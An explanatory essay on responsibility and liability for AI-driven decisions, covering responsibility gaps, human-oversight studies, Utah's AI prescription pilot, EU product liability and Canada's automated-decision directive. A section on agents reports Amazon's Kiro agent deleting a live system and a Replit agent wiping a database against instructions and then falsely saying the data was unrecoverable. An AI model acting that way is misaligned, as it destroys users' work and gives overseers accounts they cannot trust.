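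Grammatical research on company documents has begun only recently. In *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, Lee (2026) plans to code documents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI sentence by sentence, recording whether the responsible party is the company, the AI system, the user, the developer or an abstract institution. The project report has no findings yet. A particularly useful finding would be whether the party named as responsible differs between texts written for the public and texts written to shape a model's behaviour.

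### Documents that direct a model

Some companies now publish documents that describe how their AI models should behave. The best-known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Their rules have a different grammatical subject from those in ordinary guidelines. In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the party that "should" do something is usually "the assistant", meaning the model. The document explains how the model should handle conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users.

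A refused loan applicant may have no role in that structure. If a bank used a model internally to assess her file, the bank would give the instructions and its employee would be the user. She would become a user only if the bank let her question the model herself. OpenAI's rules might then require the model to answer her honestly, but that would not give it the authority to change the decision.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar structure. Claude should take instructions from Anthropic, "operators" (the businesses that use the model) and users, and should also consider the interests of other people its work affects, which would include the applicant. The constitution is more explicit about responsibility than most guidelines, describing Anthropic as "ultimately responsible for Claude". It also states that operators take on responsibility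 for appropriate use on their platforms by accepting the company's usage policies.

Neither statement fully answers the applicant's question. She could infer that the bank answers for using Claude in lending and that Anthropic answers for the model, but the constitution sets out no procedure for her to question either. It also encourages Claude to take ownership of its choices and their consequences. As advice about a model's character, this is compatible with the rule that only people and organisations are answerable, but it would conflict with that rule if a bank let the model's apology replace its own.

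The companies' usage policies assign duties to deployers more clearly than either document does. Under the policies OpenAI published in October 2025, customers may not automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, without human review. Anthropic's policy, updated in September 2025, lists loan approvals and creditworthiness among high-risk uses. When the model's output for these uses goes to consumers, a qualified professional must review it first, the customer must disclose that it uses AI, and the customer is responsible for the accuracy of the result.

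For a bank that uses such a model, these terms specify who must act and roughly when, and the bank can lose access to the model if it breaches them. But the bank owes this duty to the AI company, not to the applicant. If the applicant knew which model the bank had used, she could report a suspected breach to the company, which would then decide whether to act.

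## Whether anyone is responsible when a machine decides

Guidelines that rule out holding the machine responsible, such as UNESCO's Recommendation, assume that some person or organisation is always responsible. Some philosophers doubt this. If a machine harms someone in a way nobody could have predicted or prevented, blaming the person most closely involved may be as mistaken as blaming the machine.

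### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued in five steps that machines that learn create such gaps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions. She needs foresight and control.
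2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has both. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave, so she is responsible if it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that case, and nobody else had more control.
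5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

In one of his examples, lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but not what a lift will do on a given morning. The lifts learn by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work rather than defects that someone failed to remove.

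The loan formula leaves no such gap, because anyone can read it and the data firm could have checked the false debt. Suppose instead that the scoring company uses a model that adjusts itself every night to the latest repayments. One week it starts giving lower scores to people who apply after midnight. Nobody chose that rule or knew about it when the bank refused the applicant.

Most of today's language models do not change in this way, because their developers fix the learned numbers before release. The third step still partly applies to them. Matthias observed that people can examine a neural network only by testing it from outside, and no set of tests covers every input.

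### Objections to the argument

A person may be responsible for a harm even without control at the moment it happens. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that rejects Matthias's conclusion, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she chose to drive and knew the risk. Deploying an unpredictable system is likewise a choice.

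Matthias partly anticipated this. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but added that there might have been no safer system to sell. That excuse depends on the fifth step, which is weak in lending because a short fixed formula can score loan applicants. A bank that chooses a self-adjusting model instead takes a risk it could have avoided.

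The foresight condition is harder to dismiss. The chapter argues that, to be responsible, people need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular accident. Owners of self-driving cars know, or ought to know, that such cars can hit cyclists. The bank could likewise foresee that its model would sometimes refuse people for bad reasons, even if it could not foresee that the model would penalise late-night applications.

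But the description cannot be too general. "Something may go wrong" is true of every machine, and if foreseeing that were enough, users would be responsible for everything their machines did. Even on the chapter's account, there can be a gap in responsibility when the consequences are truly unforeseeable. A reasonable test is whether ordinary precautions against the foreseeable kind of harm would have caught the unforeseen case. A weekly check on which inputs had gained weight would probably have revealed the midnight rule, so the scoring company would be at fault if it had made no such check.

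Some writers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a serious problem. Simpson and Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone involved took reasonable care. Society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people disagree about what it means for AI. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. This may be true of choices so painful that people are better off not having to make them, but it hardly applies to refusing a loan.

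In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that someone can be responsible even when nobody is to blame. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened. On this view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable for it, even if they were not at fault.

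Kiener concludes that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, a self-driving car speeds up because its software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and it skids because its owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither factor alone would have caused the crash. The engineer and the owner must both answer for it, and neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

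This is the best defence of the claim that a human is always responsible, at least where somebody had a duty to prevent the harm. It works by requiring little of the responsible person. Kiener accepts that a blameless person can answer briefly, for example by saying that they tried and failed for reasons beyond their control. The bank, the scoring company and the data firm could each send the applicant that answer and still leave her without a loan.

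### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, the one about blame. Here are all four, with examples from lending.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The midnight rule, if the scoring company had taken every reasonable precaution |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | The loan officer cannot tell the applicant why she confirmed the refusal |
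| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to a public forum | A state-owned lender cannot explain its refusals because a contractor keeps the model secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The scoring company's engineers think fairness is the bank's concern |

Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps, and a fixed formula can also create the last three. When public agencies automate their work, discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to the programmers and data analysts who turn the law into software, and whose work the public rarely sees. Private contractors may also be unable or unwilling to explain errors, as happened with systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

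A guideline can give engineers a duty to look for harm and require a bank to keep the records it needs to explain a refusal. It cannot make anyone deserve blame, because blame depends on what the person knew and could have done. "A human is always responsible" is therefore a sensible rule about who must prevent harm and answer for it, but it is false if it means that someone is always at fault.

### Many hands

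In other cases several people are at fault and none stands out. Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which discusses governments where many officials contribute to each decision. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official by what that person caused and chose.

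Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s and added three more barriers to accountability, all of which remain familiar. Developers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 shows how the problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap. Nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* observes that several people were responsible, and that the difficulty was working out each one's share. A better investigation can help with that, but it cannot find a culprit in a true responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible.

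The false debt is a case of many hands, and an investigator with access to all three firms' records could probably settle it in a day. Some philosophers think most supposed responsibility gaps are like this. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap reduces either to many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. This argument fits lending better than Matthias's lifts, where even a complete record might show that everyone acted reasonably.

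### The nearest human

The usual remedy for both problems is human oversight, in which a person can monitor, correct or overrule the system. Matthias rejected it in a footnote. He argued that a cancer-detecting system for regions without pathologists has no pathologist to check it, and that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. The second claim is too strong, because a system can still save time when an expert checks its work, although it saves less time the more the expert checks.

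A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar effect in automated systems. The nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its makers. Porter and colleagues warn that keeping a human in the loop to avoid responsibility gaps can have this result.

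The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the standard example of a machine's decision causing harm, though human decisions also played a part. The car's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal investigator, the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

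The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. She was able to brake and had a duty to watch the road, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, though it would have been fairer to spread the blame more widely.

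Companies may even benefit from this arrangement. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that required human review is often a "liability shield", because it makes the operator who should have stopped the action accountable. They set three conditions for genuine oversight: the reviewer must know why the system proposes an action, what data it used and whether anyone can undo the result; she must have time to consider this; and the system must be unable to proceed if she says no. The loan officer who saw only a score lacked the information required by the first condition, even if the bank's policy allowed her to overrule the score.

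### Whether reviewers catch errors

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people cannot reliably do what most of these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the human who checks them. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

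In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of those scans.

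Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor was given six cases, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

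The evidence closest to the loan case comes from a 2025 study for the European Commission, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking, from Italy and Germany, make hiring or lending decisions using an AI's recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

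The way an employer organises the checking can make people worse at it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who also had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. A loan officer who has to write a report each time she overrules a score has the same incentive to avoid extra work by agreeing with it.

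These experiments included many planted errors, sometimes in half the cases. Real systems may be wrong far less often, which probably makes reviewers less alert. But the studies measure how badly people do when the machine is wrong, and a reviewer who catches a fifth of the errors is still better than no reviewer. Oversight fails mainly when an organisation relies on it as the only safeguard.

A reviewer who looks at one case at a time cannot see some errors. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) created artificial records for 6,000 loan accounts handled by an imaginary AI agent. They programmed the agent to guess each customer's sex from the name and to treat those it took to be women more harshly. It proposed a freeze or other adverse action about six percentage points more often for them than for other customers with equal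 risk.

The test found the bias because the authors compared thousands of accounts. In their example, a human reviewer approves about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and no single proposal would look wrong. The authors recommend having reviewers decide before they see the machine's recommendation, and checking a sample of the cases in which they agreed with it. Most organisations either check only the disagreements or check nothing.

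### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 reduces human oversight in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake could do.

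| Stage | What the physician does | What she can still prevent | Who is best placed to answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | The patient receiving the wrong treatment | The physician for approving it, the company for proposing it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | Further use of the wrong treatment | The company for the prescription, the physician for failing to correct it |
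| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Future mistakes of the same kind | The company, unless the prescription was in the sample |

The last column applies the distinctions above and is not part of the pilot's rules. In the first stage, the physician decides about each patient, so she can be at fault for a bad decision. By the third stage, no doctor sees most prescriptions. Blaming the physician for a prescription outside the sample would make her a moral crumple zone.

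Relaxing checks on the AI gradually is sensible if the early stages reveal how often it goes wrong, but they can miss rare mistakes. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 500. The chance that it makes none among the first 100 patients is 0.998 to the power of 100, or 82%, and among the first 500 it is still 37%. If the AI then treats 500 people a week and the physician checks a sample of 25, she has a one-in-20 chance of seeing any given mistake. She is even less likely to catch mistakes if she doesn't recognise every one she sees.

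Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, "it is not a defense" that generative AI committed a violation of consumer protection law. The Act also lets the state relax rules for companies that test AI, through agreements that can lower fines and set out when a company must repay its users. Any rule that the agreement does not waive still applies.

Like UNESCO, Utah rules out blaming the machine, and Utah's rule is legally binding. But the Act does not specify who must answer to a patient whose prescription no doctor reviewed. The agreement for each pilot could specify this in one sentence, making the company answerable for every prescription and the physician only for those she reviewed.

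### Agents that act across several companies

The Utah system performs one task within one company's service, but an AI agent can act through several companies' systems. An agent is software that carries out a series of actions with little supervision. Suppose the bank's agent runs on another firm's language model and requests a score from the scoring company's agent, which fetches the record from the data firm. The false debt passes through all of these systems in seconds. If each company logs only its own messages, nobody can reconstruct how the refusal came about.

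Medsker and Virmani describe two simpler failures, each involving one company's tool. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in a cost-tracking service. Instead, it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. It required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended the rule to agents.

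The authors regard the engineer as a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame but could not have stopped the agent in time. Amazon had a point about the permissions, since narrower ones would have prevented the deletion. But it matters more that the company was responsible for deciding what an agent could do with an engineer's access.

The second case involved an agent from the software company Replit, which wiped a customer's database despite an instruction to change nothing. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did. An agent's account of a failure is therefore poor evidence of who caused it, and Medsker and Virmani want companies to record every action and data request as it happens, including exchanges between agents.

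Some agents may have no owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They suggest that courts could seize such an agent's money or software, much as they can seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. This could compensate a victim if the agent had money, but it would not provide anyone who could explain why the agent acted as it did.

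For agents that do have an owner, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a simpler principle, that oversight is a control and does not transfer accountability. They separate an agent's work into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and ask who answers for each. In their example, a lender's employee approves an agent's proposals to freeze customers' accounts. The lender remains answerable despite her approval, because it gave the agent its task and designed the review. They present this as their own position, since no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the employee who reviews its actions.

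The principle is right about the lender, but it does not excuse every reviewer. An employee with enough time, the relevant data and real authority to refuse can be at fault for approving a bad proposal. As Kiener argues, the employee's responsibility would then add to the company's rather than reduce it. The principle helps less in dividing responsibility among companies. The bank delegated the loan decision to its agent and the scoring company delegated the score to its own, so each remains accountable for what it delegated. The applicant still needs a rule that determines which company must deal with her complaint.

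## Liability and named officers: how binding rules assign responsibility

Liability is a duty to pay for or repair harm, and the law can impose it on someone who did nothing blameworthy. A legislature can therefore decide who pays for a harmful decision while philosophers still disagree about whether anyone is to blame. Governments can also order a particular official to answer for a system, regardless of who built it.

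### Being liable without being to blame

Suppose the false debt cost the loan applicant €600 in extra interest because she borrowed elsewhere before anyone corrected the record. The law could make a company pay her on several grounds.

| Kind of liability | What she must prove | Whether the company's care matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The company owed her a duty of care and breached it, which caused her loss | Yes, reasonable care is a defence |
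| Strict | The company's activity caused her loss | No, though the law may allow narrow defences |
| Product (usually strict) | A defect in the product caused a kind of harm that the law covers | No, but she has to prove the defect |

Even legal fault can differ from blame. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she was on her third lesson and doing her best. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the bank might have to pay for the loan officer's carelessness even if its managers had done nothing wrong.

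Legislators have practical reasons for choosing strict liability. A manufacturer profits from its product, is usually best placed to make it safer and can spread the cost of accidents through its prices. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) calls liability without fault the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk".

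Strict liability avoids much of Matthias's responsibility gap, because requiring a manufacturer to pay for damage it could not foresee does not imply that it behaved badly. The drawback is that a company that must pay regardless of how careful it was may be able to settle the claim without ever explaining what it did.

### What guidelines recommend about liability

Only a minority of guidelines mention liability, and those that do often leave it to existing law or recommend that another body study it. A House of Lords committee, whose 2018 report appears in the survey by Jobin and colleagues, heard conflicting evidence on whether existing law was adequate. It recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, investigate.

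India's 2018 national AI strategy, from the government think tank NITI Aayog, preferred negligence to strict liability. It suggested protecting companies that had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor their products, and making each party pay only for its share of the harm. This would reward care and might encourage investment, but the loan applicant would recover nothing if all three companies had been careful. If all three had been negligent, she might have to pursue each one for its share of the €600.

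ELI's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022), from an association of European lawyers, are worded much more like law. Under the third principle, an automated decision "shall be attributed to the operator", who may not deny responsibility for it merely because a machine made it. The first principle requires the operator to ensure that the system complies with whatever law would apply if a human made the decision.

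Attribution alone would not get the loan applicant her €600, however, because a refusal can be the bank's own decision and still be lawful.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Ordinary negligence law was enough to hold the airline liable in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

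The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a form of fault liability. The law firm Lerners lists the elements: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, it negligently gave him untrue or misleading information through the chatbot, and he relied on that information and lost money. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

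Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted by Sookman (2024) in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". It called this a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was just part of the website. This was the tribunal's description of where the argument led, and the airline may never have claimed outright that its chatbot was a legal person.

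The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal also had no occasion to decide whether a supplier should share the cost, because apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot, as another law firm observes (Lenczner Slaght, 2024).

The loan applicant could not simply copy Moffatt's claim, because Moffatt relied on the false statement himself, whereas in her case the bank relied on the false debt. Negligent misrepresentation would fit a claim by the bank against the data firm better than one by her. Moffatt could also use an online tribunal for small disputes without a lawyer, while many people would not go to an ordinary court over €600.

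### The AI Act's separate duties for developers and deployers

The AI Act divides the work of preventing harm between the developer and the deployer, and lets regulators penalise either one for neglecting its part, but it does not give victims compensation. For credit scoring, the developer's and deployer's duties apply from December 2027.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must assess its risks, test and document it, write instructions for use and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions and, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. VDE, a German technical association, describes oversight as a shared task in which the developer builds the technical means and the deployer supplies the people.

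In the loan example, the scoring company would have to give the bank a system whose output a loan officer can interpret and override, and the bank would have to choose an officer who can do both. If she saw only a score, a regulator could ask whether the scoring company had failed to provide more information or the bank had failed to pass it on to her. These duties are much more exact than a principle that makes "AI actors" accountable according to their roles.

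Companies may still do the minimum. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight. A chart can show that the loan officer reports to a credit manager, but not that she has ten minutes for each application or that anyone would support her if she overruled a score. The Act also does not require the bank to tell an applicant who the overseer is.

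The duties are also poorly suited to the false debt. The developer must examine the data it uses to train and test the system, but this applicant's record may not be part of that data. The deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only if it controls the data. The bank may have no control over a record that goes straight from the data firm to the scoring company. Even if it did, a record of a false debt could still count as relevant to a loan.

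### Software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation. It replaces a 1985 law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive covers products put on the market after that date. Claims about older products will therefore stay under the old rules.

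Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the 1985 law. The new directive settles this by counting software, including AI systems, as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. It treats AI developers as manufacturers. It does not treat information as a product, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

The preamble also covers systems that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which almost directly addresses Matthias's argument. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence.

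Claimants often lack the evidence to show what went wrong inside a complex system. Under the new rules, as EUbusiness summarises them, an injured person can ask a court for access to evidence. The procedure works as follows:

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
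4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

Guidelines that call for explainability set no penalty for an opaque system. Under liability law that includes a rebuttable presumption against the manufacturer, a manufacturer that cannot explain its own system may be unable to rebut that presumption and may lose the case as a result.

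The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically certified psychological damage), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not compensate for purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. Matthias's executive, who missed a meeting because a self-learning lift kept him waiting, would have no claim, though he might have one if the lift had injured him.

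The directive does not cover the loan applicant's €600 loss because it is purely financial. Even if it did, the mistake was in the data firm's record, which is information rather than a product, and the scoring software may have worked as its makers intended.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped her more. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 to make claims under national fault rules easier to prove. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* describes its main tools as lighter demands for evidence, powers for courts to request evidence from AI developers, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions. The proposed directive did not exclude financial losses where national law already compensated them.

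The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI. American pressure may have influenced the decision, but the proposal already faced opposition from the Parliament's internal market committee, which considered it "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

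IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports another reason for the withdrawal. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. Directives do leave room for national differences, but national rules can also differ without one. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the withdrawal leaves the EU with no common rules on fault liability for AI, and claimants generally depend on national law.

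Axel Voss, who was guiding the proposal through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty and "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin). He overstates the case, since courts can apply ordinary negligence law to AI, as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*. His complaint about unequal power is stronger, because Moffatt could show the tribunal what the chatbot had told him, while the loan applicant would need documents that only the companies hold.

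Even so, the proposal might not have covered the applicant. Its preamble excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI had only supplied information or advice, on the theory that the victim could trace such harm to a person. If the loan officer's confirmation counted as a human decision, she would have had to rely on ordinary law, even though the officer had seen only a score.

### Canada's directive, step by step

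Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong. Canada's federal government also makes a senior official responsible for an automated system before anyone uses it, under its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but not private banks.

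The directive's scope is otherwise broad. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision and the software only supplies a score. It also covers simple systems whose rules people wrote using their own judgement, so a department could not avoid it by arguing that a hand-written formula is not AI. It does not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

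The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for complying. An assistant deputy minister is a senior civil servant, not a politician. The deputy head, who runs the department, can give the responsibility to someone else. The official's duties include testing for bias, checking that data is "relevant, accurate, up-to-date", and telling people how they can challenge a decision. According to the law firm Osler, the department must still comply when it uses an outside supplier.

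Before using the system, the department completes a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about precautions up to 77. If the department scores at least 80% on precautions, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's impact level.

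Suppose a department gives a system 90 of 169 points for risk (53%), which puts it in Level III. With 61 points for precautions (79%), the system stays in Level III. One more point, for a total of 62 (81%), lowers the risk score to 76.5 (45%) and moves the system to Level II, where a human does not have to make the final decision.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and it must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer. On risk questions, a department's lack of knowledge therefore makes a system look safer. But the department has to publish the results, so outsiders can look for answers that seem too favourable.

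**Applying the requirements.** The 2023 text sets these requirements for each level.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published online | Explanation to each person refused a benefit or service | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | Humans take part at set points, and one makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
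| Expert review | None | At least one expert or a published specification | Same as Level II | At least two experts or a published specification |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, a person who is refused gets an explanation without having to ask, even if an officer made the final decision. The directive is better on this point than California's rules, which let a company avoid explaining a decision by involving a qualified person in it.

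A breach of these duties can lead to any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act. The official therefore answers mainly to the government, and the directive gives someone who is refused no right to compensation. Mabkhout argues in *Directive* that instruments of this kind lack truly binding legal status. These instruments bind officials as employees, but a member of the public would normally have to challenge the decision itself under administrative law.

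The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *SCITUS* (2026) notes that existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply. The proposals behind the change, published in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required the assistant deputy minister to approve systems at the two lower levels, departments to record each time a human overruled the software, and explanations to include the main factors and how officers used the output. The draft also left out the section on consequences, although the government's general rules on compliance would presumably still apply.

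### Whether naming an official helps the person affected

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published impact assessment and an expert review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents emphasised transparency and safeguards, but applicants could not tell how decisions were made and tried to work out the criteria from one another's experiences. The assessment also failed to capture the harm that long waits caused.

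People who post about visas online may be more confused or frustrated than other applicants, so the study cannot measure how common the problem is. It does show that a department can publish the required documents without making its decisions understandable to the people they affect. The Treasury Board can easily check whether an assistant deputy minister has published a required assessment, but judging whether thousands of explanations make sense takes much more work.

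### Voluntary frameworks that assign roles

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations of any kind. It recommends that they document who is responsible for managing AI risks, and it places responsibility for decisions about those risks on executive leadership. It also recommends giving end users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes.

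A bank that adopted NIST's framework might make its chief risk officer responsible for the scoring system and open an appeals desk. In one respect, this would give the applicant more than Canada's directive, which doesn't cover private banks. But the bank could choose a different officer, or decide that the framework doesn't suit its business, without breaking any rule. Canada's directive sets the default role in advance, so a department has a responsible official even if it has never discussed the question.

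Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, applies the same idea to software agents. It recommends that organisations make humans meaningfully accountable, allocate responsibilities internally and among outside suppliers, and set checkpoints where a person must approve an agent's action. The bank could require approval before its agent refuses anyone, and could require the scoring company by contract to record every data source. Those records would help the bank trace the false debt, but neither measure would give the applicant her own claim against the scoring company.

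| Question | Canada's directive (2023 text) | NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The assistant deputy minister, unless the deputy head names someone else | Executive leadership, and whoever the organisation chooses |
| Must do what? | Assess, test and explain the system; check its data | Document roles, manage risks, provide a way to appeal |
| To whom? | Refused people for explanations; the Treasury Board for compliance | Mostly the organisation itself; affected communities for appeals |
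| When? | Before use, and with each refusal from Level II upwards | Throughout the system's life; the organisation sets the timing |
| What follows from a breach? | Any measure the Treasury Board considers appropriate | Nothing |

### Who would pay for the false debt

If a Canadian federal department had run the loan programme, its assistant deputy minister would have been responsible for checking that the applicant's data was accurate, even though another firm supplied it. No similar rule covers a private Canadian bank. *SCITUS* reports that a bill to regulate AI in the private sector lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

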